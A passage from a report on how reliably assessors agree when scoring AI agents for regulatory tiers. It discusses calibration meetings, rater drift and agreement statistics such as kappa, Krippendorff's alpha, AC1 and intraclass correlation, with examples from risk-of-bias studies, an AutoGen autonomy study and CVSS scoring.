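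Scores stop being independent when assessors talk while they work or open a file that already contains a colleague's scores. This often shows in their written reasons, where two assessors may cite the same log line in the same words or misread a payment limit in the same way. Scoring software can prevent most of this by hiding all scores until everyone has submitted.

Once the scores are visible, junior assessors may defer to a senior one. Having the most junior assessor explain first helps to prevent this. To detect it, the organiser needs to keep the original scores and count the changes. If assessors changed 14 scores during the meeting and 12 of them moved to the senior assessor's score, either she is unusually persuasive or the others are deferring to her. Scoring the new agents alone in step 6 helps to show which. If the others learned her interpretation, they will still agree with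 her, but if they were only deferring, the old differences will return.

Discussion can end in a consensus that hides the disagreement. If the two assessors who gave batch approvals a 0 and a 3 settle on 1, neither reading of the decision tree supports their score, and the word "particular" is as vague as before. A sign of this is a changed score in the minutes with no matching change in the rubric. CERT/CC calculated the kappas in its SSVC pilot after a meeting of this kind, so they probably overstate how much the same analysts would have agreed when scoring alone.

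### Habits that outsiders do not share

Assessors who train together can agree almost perfectly with each other and still differ from other assessors. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned four doctoral students of physical therapy to minimal or intensive training in Cochrane's older risk-of-bias tool, two to each. None of the students had judged the risk of bias in clinical trials before. Both pairs heard a one-hour lecture. The intensive pair also received detailed instructions for the subject and practised on ten articles, and an experienced assessor went through their answers after the fifth and the tenth. Their training took about eight hours in all. The students then assessed 56 other trials, and the researchers compared their answers with those of two experienced assessors.

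| Question about the trial | Minimal pair, with each other | Intensive pair, with each other | Minimal pair, with the experts | Intensive pair, with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the allocation to treatments random? | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Did the trial conceal the next allocation from recruiters? | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Were patients unaware of their treatment? | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
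| Were therapists unaware of it? | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Were the people measuring outcomes unaware of it? | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Did missing outcome data bias the result? | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

All the figures are weighted kappas. The experts' columns use the answers each pair settled on after discussion. Eight hours of training raised the students' agreement with each other from slight to almost perfect. Their agreement with the experts also improved on every question, by 0.09 to 0.52, but the improvement was statistically significant only for concealment and missing data.

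On the question about the people measuring outcomes, the two intensively trained students agreed with each other on all 56 trials, but their kappa with the experts was only 0.41. The prevalence effect cannot explain the low kappa, because the experts' ratings were well spread, with 22 trials at low risk, 12 unclear and 22 at high risk. The students apparently shared a way of answering that the experts did not use, even though one of the experts had trained them. Experts who had no part in the training would probably have agreed with them less.

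Each group had only two students, so some of the difference between the pairs may come from the individuals rather than the training. Still, da Costa and colleagues conclude that disagreement within a team matters less than disagreement between teams, because a team normally discusses its differences before publishing. This conclusion fits legal scoring well. If a regulator accredits several assessment firms, each firm could report near-perfect internal agreement while a developer's tier still depended on which firm it hired. Calibration sessions should therefore include people from other firms, or the organizers should at least send those firms some of the same evidence files.

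### Writing the decisions down

A group that has settled its disputes can pass its decisions on in written instructions. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) measured agreement before and after this step in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*. Four assessors applied RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool, to 16 trials of cannabis and cannabinoids for multiple sclerosis. On the first five trials, their agreement on the overall judgement was slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.15. Kappa for the separate domains on those trials ranged from −0.24 to 0.30, according to the team's conference abstract, *Reliability and applicability of RoB 2*.

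They then wrote instructions for answering the tool's questions for this disease and these treatments. With the instructions, kappa for the overall judgement was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the remaining eleven. The average time per trial fell from 168.5 to 41 minutes. Calibration and drafting took about 40 hours, although the earlier abstract gave about 55 hours over three months.

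On the same five trials, agreement rose from −0.15 to 0.11. The 0.42 comes from eleven later trials that played no part in the first exercise, which makes it a fairer figure than most. But those trials may have been easier, so the difference between −0.15 and 0.42 may overstate the improvement. There was also no comparison group that practised without instructions, so practice may account for part of the gain. Only the people who wrote the instructions used them, so it is unclear whether other assessors would reach the same judgements by following the document.

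A separate study led by Minozzi (2022) found that many published reviews did not follow the general guidance for RoB 2, because they rated each study as a whole instead of rating each result. Assessors could likewise fail to follow a regulator's handbook, especially if it grows by a clause after every dispute. A clause about forty payments in one batch does not settle how to treat forty emails in one batch. If assessors in later sessions keep asking questions that the handbook already answers, it has become too long or too hard to search.

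### Why the practice cases flatter the rubric

Assessors nearly always agree more on the cases they used to revise a rubric than on new ones. Suppose two assessors score 20 practice agents and differ on eight. They discuss the eight, add a rubric clause for each, and score the same 20 agents again. They now agree on all of them, partly because they remember the answers and partly because each clause settles the case that prompted it.

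The assessors then score 20 new agents, which would have caused about eight disputes under the old wording. If five of the eight clauses cover common features, such as daily payment caps, and the other three each cover an oddity of a single product, the new wording prevents about five of those disputes. The assessors then agree on about 17 of the 20 agents, or 85 per cent. This is better than the 60 per cent expected under the old wording, but lower than the 100 per cent suggested by their second look at the practice agents.

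Stopping calibration after a good round inflates the reported agreement, even when every round uses new agents. Suppose the assessors would agree on 75 per cent of agents in the long run, and revising the rubric makes no difference. They score 20 new agents in each round and stop as soon as they agree on 17 or more. Their chance of reaching 17 is about 23 per cent in each round and about 72 per cent within five rounds. They would then report at least 85 per cent agreement for a rubric that had not improved. To avoid this, they can run a final round and publish its result whatever it is.

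Two 2026 papers on evaluating AI agents refined their criteria until the human assessors agreed, and both report agreement on the same cases used for that refinement. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues kept full records of 800 attempts by AI agents at 100 research tasks. Experts used the records to list 45 kinds of failure. Three experts then independently labelled a sample of 50 records, sharpened the definitions and labelled again, reaching a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth and last round.

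Chance can explain little of that figure, since each expert made 45 judgements about each of 50 records. Some of it could still come from the experts remembering the records or from definitions tailored to them. Fei and colleagues report no agreement figure for the other 750 records, so we don't know whether the experts would agree as well on those. They also tested an AI judge on the same 50 records, where its kappa with the experts was 0.75 for individual kinds of failure, and then used it to label all 800.

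A single overall kappa also hides differences in agreement between kinds of failure. Fei and colleagues note that experts agree more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than on failures of reasoning. For this reason they are less confident about one group of failures, though they don't report its kappa. That group includes stopping too early and sticking with an approach that has already failed, which are about the closest items on their list to goal persistence.

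Shi and colleagues followed a similar procedure but got a much worse result. Their two assessors scored the software independently, compared scores and reasons, and revised the anchors, repeating this until they reached what Shi and colleagues call high agreement. Yet the published kappa, averaged over the eleven qualities with more weight on the important ones, was 0.34. Kappa was 0.62 for whether the software runs, 0.07 for how well it handles errors, and 0.00 for how readable the code is.

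The prevalence effect probably explains part of the gap, especially the kappa of zero for readability, where both assessors always scored within one point of the reference. The assessors did much better at judging whether the software deserved a 0 or something higher, matching the reference in 92.9 per cent of cases. "High agreement" may fairly describe that figure but not the exact scores, which would matter if a legal cut-off fell between 1 and 2.

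These figures, too, come from the calibration set. Shi and colleagues also adjusted an AI judge's instructions over several rounds to match the reference scores, but its kappa with the reference was still only 0.17. The judge would probably do no better on software that was not used to adjust its instructions.

Holding some agents back for the final test uses up cases quickly. Once assessors have discussed a test agent and changed the rubric because of it, that agent can be used only for practice, and the next test needs new ones. The 2025 AI Agent Index covers only 30 products. A regulator who reserved 15 of them would have enough for one modest test, or for three tests of five agents each, which would be too small to show much. Using different configurations of the same product would provide more cases, but assessors who had scored one configuration would already know something about the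 next.

### Drift after the training

Assessor drift is a gradual change in how assessors apply a rubric whose wording has stayed the same. Suppose two assessors in the same office begin to accept a daily summary email as human approval. Both lower their scores for directness of impact, so they still agree with each other as much as before. A developer whose agent they scored in January would face stricter duties than a competitor whose similar agent they scored in November.

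There is little evidence on how quickly this happens or how long the gains from training last. Maniar retested the surgeons' agreement after a delay, which is the right design, but the training had produced no significant gain, so the retest could not show how long a gain lasts. No study appears to have followed assessors of AI agents over months or years.

A regulator can check whether assessors' scoring has drifted by mixing old cases into their ordinary workload. This is easier for AI agents than for job interviews or surgery, because an assessor can score exactly the same evidence file a year later, even if the product has changed. The organiser removes the product's name and compares the new scores with the reference scores. If several assessors have drifted in the same direction, comparing them only with each other would not reveal it. Well-known agents are hard to disguise, so obscure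 or invented products make the best old cases.

### What training can repair

Training works best when assessors disagree because they interpret a level differently. In the study by da Costa and colleagues, agreement with the experts rose most on missing outcome data. The dispute over batch approvals comes from a difference in interpretation. Once the rubric defines what counts as approval and assessors have practised on two or three examples, most should score such agents alike.

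Missing evidence is harder to deal with, because training can lead assessors to agree without learning the facts. The experts in the same study found that 42 of the 56 trials had reported too little to show whether anybody concealed the allocation. The intensively trained students still agreed well with the experts on this question, helped by rules for judging poorly reported trials, but nobody learned whether those trials had concealed the allocation. Similarly, assessors may all mark the invoice agent's payment limit "cannot be determined" without finding out whether the bank enforces it. They would need the developer's records or a test run to find out.

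More training will not settle a dispute about the concept. For example, two assessors may score the invoice agent's goal persistence differently because one looks at the unprocessed invoices and the other at the two-week wait. The trainer can check for this by asking each of them to explain the other's score. If one of them can't, they have probably misunderstood each other or the rubric, and more discussion may help. If both explain it correctly and neither wants to change their score, they disagree about what persistence means. A trainer could drill them in one of the two meanings and get excellent agreement, but would then be making the regulator's decision. The regulator has to choose a meaning openly and be ready to defend it to developers whose agents are placed in a higher tier because of it.

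## Designing the agreement test and choosing the statistic

Training assessors in one meaning of goal persistence does not show that other assessors would apply it the same way. To find out, a regulator needs a separate test on systems left out of calibration. The result depends on the assessors, but also on which systems and which statistic the organiser chooses.

### Choosing the assessors and the systems

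The people in the test should resemble those who will later do the scoring. They should come from several firms, learn the rubric through the ordinary training and have had no part in writing it. In the SSVC pilot, only the one outsider exposed what the method's developers had left unwritten. Everyone should score alone, and the organiser should calculate agreement before any discussion. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, followed this order. Two annotators judged samples independently, and the published figures measure their agreement before they settled their differences.

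A random sample of products shows how often assessors would disagree in practice, but most of the sample may be easy to score. Suppose 80 of every 100 agents on the market are clear cases, on which two assessors choose the same tier 98 per cent of the time. The other 20 are borderline, and the assessors agree on those only 60 per cent of the time. A random sample would show about 90 per cent agreement. A test in which half the agents are borderline would show 79 per cent, and a test with no borderline agents would show 98 per cent.

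A regulator learns most from the borderline agents, so the test should include a larger share of them than the market does. The organiser can report agreement separately for borderline and clear-cut agents, then weight the two results by market share to recover the overall figure of 90 per cent. Somebody has to decide beforehand which agents are borderline. A panel that takes no further part can do this with rough scores, which the test assessors should not see.

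The test also needs agents at every level of every property, which is hard to arrange with a single set. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, describe eight experts who rated 12 geometry problems on 14 qualities. The organisers had picked problems covering a wide range of difficulty, and the difficulty ratings were well spread. Nobody had checked the spread of the other 13 qualities, and on some of them, such as authenticity, nearly all the ratings fell at one end of the scale. Agents chosen for a good spread on directness of impact could likewise hardly vary in goal persistence, so the organiser may need a partly different set for each property.

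### Six statistics

The right statistic depends on how many assessors there are, whether the score levels have an order and whether any scores are missing.

| Statistic | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two assessors score every system, and the categories have no order | Falls when most systems are at one level |
| Weighted kappa | The same two assessors, ordered levels | The result depends on the weights |
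| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more assessors, with the same number for each system, and categories with no order | Ignores the size of a disagreement and cannot handle missing scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of assessors, any kind of scale, missing scores | Falls when most systems are at one level |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, such as an average over several properties | Falls when the systems are very alike |
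| Gwet's AC1 (AC2 for ordered levels) | Categories of which one is far more common than the rest | Can be high when assessors' scores are unrelated |

Researchers often omit chance-corrected agreement statistics. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported none. He chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the share across the whole field may be lower. Another 11 used a statistic that did not fit their design, such as an unweighted kappa on an ordered scale. Cihon and colleagues did this too in their AutoGen study, using Fleiss' kappa, which ignores the order of their three autonomy levels.

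### Weighted kappa and the cut-off

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for a near miss. On a scale from 0 to 3, like the tighter wording for the invoice agent, the two usual sets of weights are:

linear weight = 1 − (difference / 3)

quadratic weight = 1 − (difference / 3)²

Two assessors who are one level apart get a credit of 0.67 under linear weights and 0.89 under quadratic weights. The organiser applies the weights to both observed and chance agreement, then uses the ordinary kappa formula. *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) gives these weights and the formulas for the other kappa-type statistics.

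Here are invented scores for 40 agents:

| | Assessor B: 0 | Assessor B: 1 | Assessor B: 2 | Assessor B: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Assessor A: 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Assessor A: 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Assessor A: 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The assessors gave the same score to 26 agents and were one level apart on the other 14. Unweighted kappa is 0.53, linear weighted kappa is 0.69 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.83. If extra duties begin at level 2, the assessors put eight of the 40 agents in different tiers. Those eight are about a third of the 23 agents that at least one assessor put in the upper tier, and their duties depend on the assessor. Kappa for the tier alone is 0.60.

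Weighted kappa is a good measure of how well assessors use a scale, but a poor guide to how well a cut-off will work. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models that process satellite and map data. Access and deployment was the quality with the largest disagreements, yet its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912. The raters were never more than one level apart, and the paper treats the differences as minor. But all the differences were between levels 2 and 3, so if a legal tier had begun at level 3, each would have been a disagreement about a model's tier.

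An organiser who knows the cut-off should therefore calculate agreement on the tier itself, and use weighted kappa to check the scale behind it.

### Three or more assessors

With three or more assessors, raw agreement is the share of pairs that match. If two of three assessors give an agent a 2 and the third gives it a 1, one pair in three agrees. Fleiss' kappa averages this share over all the systems. For chance agreement it takes the share of all scores at each level, squares the shares and adds them up:

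chance agreement = (share at level 0)² + (share at level 1)² + …

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the assessors' pooled scores. It does not track who gave which score, so it suits a panel whose members change from system to system. With two assessors, the two statistics can differ slightly because Cohen's kappa keeps each assessor's score distribution separate.

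Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same calculation. When no scores are missing, its only change is a small correction to raw agreement:

adjusted agreement = (1 − 1/N) × raw agreement + 1/N

where N is the total number of scores. For ten systems and three assessors, N is 30. If raw agreement is 0.80 and chance agreement 0.40, Fleiss' kappa is 0.67 and alpha is 0.68.

Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ more when scores are missing. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated ratings and deleted some at random. With half the ratings missing, alpha was still accurate, but Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20 per cent because it has to drop every case with a missing rating.

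Assessors of AI agents do not leave scores out at random. They write "cannot be determined" when the evidence is thin, which probably means the agent is hard to score. Krippendorff's alpha ignores these missing scores, and drops the agent entirely if only one score remains, so it will overstate agreement. Recalculating alpha with "cannot be determined" as its own category would show by how much.

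Alpha can also account for the order of levels, which can greatly change the result. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists grade 50 breast cancer samples. For one measure with ten levels, exact agreement was only 10 per cent. Alpha was 0.20 with the levels treated as unrelated categories and 0.81 with their order taken into account, because the pathologists' grades were usually close.

### The prevalence effect in the AutoGen study

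The prevalence effect can reduce kappa to zero. In the study of geospatial models, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every case the same score, because raw agreement then equals chance agreement.

The AutoGen study shows a milder version. Cihon and colleagues published a kappa for each attribute and the consensus levels of the ten applications, but not the three researchers' individual scores. The consensus levels can stand in for the individual scores in estimating chance agreement. For actions, no application was at the low level, two were at the middle and eight at the high level, so

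chance agreement = 0² + 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68

raw agreement = 0.68 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.78

For orchestration the consensus levels were more even, with two low, five middle and three high. Chance agreement is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38, and a kappa of 0.67 implies raw agreement of about 0.80. The same steps give the other rows:

| Attribute | Low, middle, high | Chance agreement | Published kappa | Implied raw agreement | Implied AC1 |
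|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0, 2, 8 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Environment | 1, 2, 7 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Orchestration | 2, 5, 3 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 2, 1, 7 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Observability | 5, 5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The researchers seem to have agreed about equally often on actions and on orchestration, although kappa for orchestration is more than twice kappa for actions. Both kappas could even come from the same number of disagreements. Suppose that for each attribute the three researchers were unanimous on seven applications and split two to one on the other three. If the unanimous orchestration scores were two low, four middle and one high, and the splits were high-high-middle twice and middle-middle-high once, kappa would be 0.67. If the unanimous action scores were all high, and the splits were middle-middle-high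 twice and high-high-low once, kappa would be 0.30. Both patterns match the published consensus levels if the consensus followed the majority.

The 0.78 is a rough estimate because other patterns also fit. One with four split applications gives the same kappa of 0.30 for actions but a raw agreement of 0.73.

Cihon and colleagues write that no application received a lower score on observability, but their table puts five applications at the lowest level of autonomy and none at the highest. They probably meant that no application lacked logs, which matches the table. Even if the table had these two levels reversed, chance agreement would still be 0.50.

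Their overall kappa of 0.64 is also higher than the average of the five separate kappas, 0.54, probably because they pooled all the scores. The 50 consensus scores consist of 10 low, 15 middle and 25 high, which gives a chance agreement of 0.38, compared with an average of 0.53 within single attributes. With an average raw agreement of 0.79, pooling gives a kappa of about 0.66, close to the published figure. Pooling raises kappa when the researchers agree that applications score high on actions and lower on observability, but this difference between attributes doesn't help anybody tell one application from another. A regulator should ask for a separate kappa for each attribute.

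### Whether AC1 solves the problem

Gwet's AC1 keeps the kappa formula but changes chance agreement. For three levels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives it as

chance agreement = [sum of share × (1 − share) over the levels] / (3 − 1)

For actions, chance agreement is (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.16, and AC1 is (0.78 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.73. By AC1, raters agreed slightly more on actions than on orchestration.

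Statisticians disagree about whether this is an improvement. Quarfoot and Levine favour AC2, the version for ordered levels. They simulated eight assessors with a fixed tendency to agree and varied only how the cases were spread over nine levels. In their clearest example, the average kappa-type result ranged from 0.43 to 0.94, while AC2 stayed between 0.87 and 0.92. For the authenticity of the geometry problems, the result ranged from 0.11 to 0.74 depending on the statistic.

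Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 can be high when the assessors' scores are unrelated. If two assessors each call 90 per cent of agents "high" and pick them at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of agents by chance. Kappa is then 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78. If they disagree on 20 per cent of agents, the most those shares allow, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is still 0.76.

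AC1 reaches these values because it assumes assessors guess on only some of the cases, and that each guess is equally likely to be either score. Kappa assumes every score could be a guess, with each score guessed as often as the assessors usually give it. Neither assumption describes a trained assessor with an evidence file very well.

Vach and Gerke's objection is more serious for a regulator, because assessors can get a high AC1 by calling everything "high". In the suggested pattern for actions, the only unanimous scores are at the highest level. A high AC1 would hide the fact that the three researchers never all placed an application at a lower level. Kappa is low partly because of this, but it is also unstable when so few applications differ from the rest.

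It helps to report agreement for each level, meaning how often, when one assessor gives that score, another does too. In the pattern for actions, this is 88 per cent for the high level and 50 per cent for the middle one. For orchestration it is 100 per cent for low, 81 per cent for middle and 63 per cent for high. A developer whose agent has just received a "middle" would understand these figures at once. They could accompany raw agreement, kappa and AC1, which *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports side by side. Spreading the test agents more evenly across the levels would help more than any of these figures, since the statistics largely agree when the levels are about equally common.

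### How uncertain a test of ten systems is

A kappa from ten systems is an estimate, and another ten systems would give a different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range for the true value, calculated by a method that should capture that value in 95 per cent of repeated studies. The calculation uses the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from study to study. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, warns that researchers often use the wrong standard error. The usual formula, built into SPSS and other statistical packages, is valid only for testing whether assessors agree better than chance. In Gwet's simulation with seven raters, the supposed 95 per cent intervals from this formula contained the true kappa 60 per cent of the time with ten cases and 56 per cent with 50.

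Gwet's replacement works from the contribution of each system to kappa. For system i,

kᵢ = (aᵢ − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) − 2 × (1 − kappa) × (cᵢ − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where aᵢ is the share of assessor pairs that agree on the system, and cᵢ is the average, over the scores that the system received, of how common each of those scores is in the whole study. The kᵢ average out to kappa, and for n systems

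variance of kappa = sum of (kᵢ − kappa)² / (n × (n − 1))

The standard error is the square root of the variance. With ten cases, intervals from this formula contained the true kappa 93 per cent of the time in the simulation.

For the suggested pattern for orchestration, with ten applications and three assessors, the formula gives a standard error of 0.17. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, the multiplier for ten cases. It runs from 0.28 to 1, after capping the upper limit at kappa's maximum. The older formula would give 0.41 to 0.93. A published kappa of 0.67 from a study of this size is therefore compatible with anything from rather poor to perfect agreement.

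Zapf and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which needs no formula. A computer draws ten systems at random from the ten in the study, putting each one back after it is drawn, and recalculates kappa. It does this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. For the pattern for actions, this interval is −0.07 to 0.46, while Gwet's formula gives 0.07 to 0.53 for the same scores. They differ because seven of the ten systems have identical scores, so each recalculated kappa depends on how often the other three are drawn. About 3 per cent of samples include none of the three, and kappa cannot be calculated for those.

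Precision improves slowly with more systems. If the pattern for orchestration held on a larger set, the margin around kappa would be about ±0.20 with 30 systems, the size of the 2025 AI Agent Index, and about ±0.10 with 100. To show that a kappa of 0.67 is above 0.60, a regulator would need more than 200 systems. A test can use fewer if the bar is lower or the assessors agree more. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, used a published table that required 59 scans for a 90 per cent chance of detecting agreement above a kappa of 0.50.

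These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of systems. Klein, following Gwet, adds the uncertainty from the choice of assessors, which researchers usually neglect, by leaving out one assessor at a time and checking how much kappa changes. This requires at least three assessors.

In the pattern for orchestration, kappa is 0.67 whether each of the three researchers was the odd one out once or the same researcher was the odd one out all three times. In the first case, leaving out any one researcher hardly changes kappa, and the standard error from the choice of assessors is about 0.02. In the second case, the other two agree perfectly, so kappa is 1 if the dissenter is left out and 0.50 if either of the others is left out. The standard error from the choice of assessors is then 0.34, twice that from the choice of systems, and the kappa of 0.67 gives almost no information about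 how a fourth assessor would score.

A regulator who wants to know how any accredited assessor would score a system will learn more from five assessors at different firms than from three in one office, even if testing each system takes longer.

### Where the customary labels come from

Researchers usually describe kappa in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands: slight, fair, moderate, substantial (0.61–0.80) and almost perfect. A kappa below 0 is "poor".

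Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Krippendorff's limits come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. He treats an alpha of at least 0.800 as enough for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the lowest value for tentative ones. These limits are rules of thumb for research, where a mistake usually leads to a wrong conclusion in a paper.

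The labels also depend on details that have little to do with how well assessors agree. In the AutoGen study, agreement on orchestration is "substantial" at 0.67 and agreement on environment just misses that label at 0.60, although the implied raw agreement is slightly higher for environment. Agreement on the 40 invented agents is "moderate" with no weights, "substantial" with linear weights and "almost perfect" with quadratic weights. Vach and Gerke add that the labels should never be applied to AC1, which usually gives higher values than kappa.

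Klein describes a more cautious way of using the scale, also from Gwet. It calculates the probability that the true kappa lies in each band, adds up these probabilities from the top band down until the total passes 95 per cent, and uses the label of the band where it stops. For the orchestration pattern, with a kappa of 0.67 and a standard error of 0.17, the total is about 60 per cent at "substantial" and about 90 per cent at "moderate", and passes 95 per cent only at "fair".

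Caban proposes stricter limits for evaluating AI agents, with a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where scores decide deployment or legal compliance. The 0.80 limit is the relevant one for tiers and a sensible starting point, but it too is a convention. It does not determine how many developers would land in the wrong tier, which also depends on how many agents are near the cut-off. Caban's advice for when alpha falls below the limit is more useful than the limit itself. He cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203, and argues that such a result means the property needs a better definition and that evaluators should not lower the limit in response.

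### Separating assessors, evidence and systems

One agreement figure cannot show whether disagreements come from the assessors, the evidence files or a few awkward systems.

The intraclass correlation is the natural tool for separating these, because it divides up the variance of the scores, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. It is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between systems:

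intraclass correlation = system variance / (system variance + assessor variance + remaining variance)

Assessor variance reflects steady differences in strictness. A second version of the intraclass correlation, for consistency, leaves it out. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions. If the two values are nearly equal, no assessor is systematically stricter than the rest. If the consistency value is clearly higher, some assessors are systematically stricter than others, and both values should be published.

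To measure the effect of evidence, the organiser needs two files for each system, compiled separately. Suppose that four assessors score 40 agents on an average of several properties. Two of them read one file for each agent and two read the other. The organiser then compares pairs of assessors:

- For two assessors who read the same file, half the average squared difference between their scores is 0.20. This comes from the assessors alone.
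- For two assessors who read different files, it is 0.40. The additional 0.20 comes from the evidence.

The assessors' average scores over all 40 agents show how strict each one is, and here they differ enough to account for 0.05 of the 0.20 that comes from assessors. If the total variance of the scores is 1.00, the division is as follows:

| Source | Variance | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
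| Real differences between systems | 0.60 | Nothing; this is what the score should measure |
| Evidence files | 0.20 | A fixed list of documents and tests for every file |
| Strictness of assessors | 0.05 | Training against reference scores |
| Remainder | 0.15 | New anchors, or nothing if it is carelessness |

The intraclass correlation is 0.80 when both assessors read the same file and 0.60 when each compiles their own. With a shared file, the test cannot separate differences between files from differences between systems. A regulator who tested assessors on shared files and then let every firm collect its own evidence would overestimate how well they would agree in practice. The AgentStripes comparisons suggest that this is a real risk, since panels agreed far better on identical files than on rebuilt ones.

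The remaining variance combines consistent differences in how assessors read certain kinds of agent with day-to-day changes in each assessor's own scoring. The old files used to detect drift can separate the two, provided that the same assessor scores a file both times. If the difference between an assessor's two scores corresponds to a variance of 0.05, the other 0.10 is stable disagreement about particular agents.

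Caban used this method in his own check. He had three language models code all 55 papers five times each, and compared their answers with his. The models repeated their own answers 95 to 100 per cent of the time when coding which agreement statistic a paper reported, so disagreements on that question were mostly real differences between coders. Alpha among the four coders was 0.834 on that question and 0.536 on whether the statistic suited the design, a question that takes judgement.

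The organiser should also count the disagreements for each agent. Suppose the 40 agents produce 30 disagreements, and 22 of them concern the six agents whose users approve actions in batches. Adding a clause about batch approval might then resolve most of the disagreements, while more training in the general rubric would waste time. If the 30 disagreements were spread evenly across the agents, no single clause would resolve most of them.

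The intraclass correlation treats scores as numbers, so the step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 2 to 3. This is easier to defend for an average over several properties than for one four-level score. The correlation also depends on how much the systems vary. If the variance from the assessors is 0.20, a test on very different agents, with a variance between systems of 0.80, gives a correlation of 0.80. A test on office assistants alone, with a variance between systems of 0.20, gives 0.50, even though the assessors are just as accurate. For a single tier, the organiser can skip the variances and compare how often assessors choose different tiers when they have the same file and when they have different files.

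## Agreement in classifications that other regulated fields rely on

Whether an alpha of 0.78 is good enough depends on how the classifications affect the people or products being classified. Several fields have based decisions on rubric-based classes for years. Security teams rank software flaws, nurses sort emergency patients, and courts hear experts' scores of how dangerous an offender is. All of these fields have had to find ways to handle disagreement between assessors. Governments have started to classify AI systems too, but so far there has been little testing of whether different assessors classify them the same way.

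### Severity scores for software flaws

CVSS, the severity score that SSVC competes with, is more like agenticness scoring than the medical and legal cases are. An analyst reads a description of the software and answers eight fixed questions, such as how an attacker would reach the flaw and whether a victim must do anything. A formula turns the answers into a base score. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical.

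Many companies use the score to decide which flaws to fix first. The payment-card industry also uses it to pass or fail merchants. Under its security standard, PCI DSS, an approved outside firm scans a merchant's internet-facing systems every three months, and the merchant normally fails if any flaw has a base score of 4.0 or more.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each from short written descriptions. They focused on three questions that experienced analysts had said cause disagreement, so the results probably understate agreement on the whole score. The last column below gives the chance that two randomly chosen participants chose the same answer, calculated from the rounded shares.

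| Question | Flaw | Answers | Chance that two participants agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the attacker reach the flaw? | Malicious download in Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 58% |
| | Malicious document in Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 52% |
| | Interception of an app's network traffic | 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent network | 46% |
| Does anyone besides the attacker have to take part? | Malicious code behind a link | 76% yes | 64% |
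| | Malicious code stored in a web page | 58% yes | 51% |
| Does the flaw affect anything beyond the vulnerable component? | Five different flaws | 60% no, 40% yes | 52% |

On the last question, which CVSS calls Scope, participants split nearly the same way for all five flaws, and one wrote that asking ten people would produce "10 coin tosses".

The question about other people's involvement is similar to directness of impact. Malicious code stored in a web page runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. Some participants answered that the victim takes part by visiting the page, which is the official answer, while others answered that the victim does nothing out of the ordinary. Similarly, the assessors who disagreed about batch approvals knew that an accountant was involved but differed on whether the accountant's action counted.

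How much these disputes matter depends on the cut-off. With typical answers to the other six questions, a flaw of this kind scores 5.4, 6.1, 6.5 or 7.2, depending on how the analyst answers the two disputed ones. All four scores fail the payment-card scan, so the disagreement would not change the merchant's result. It could change the order of repairs at a company that fixes "high" flaws first, since only 7.2 is high.

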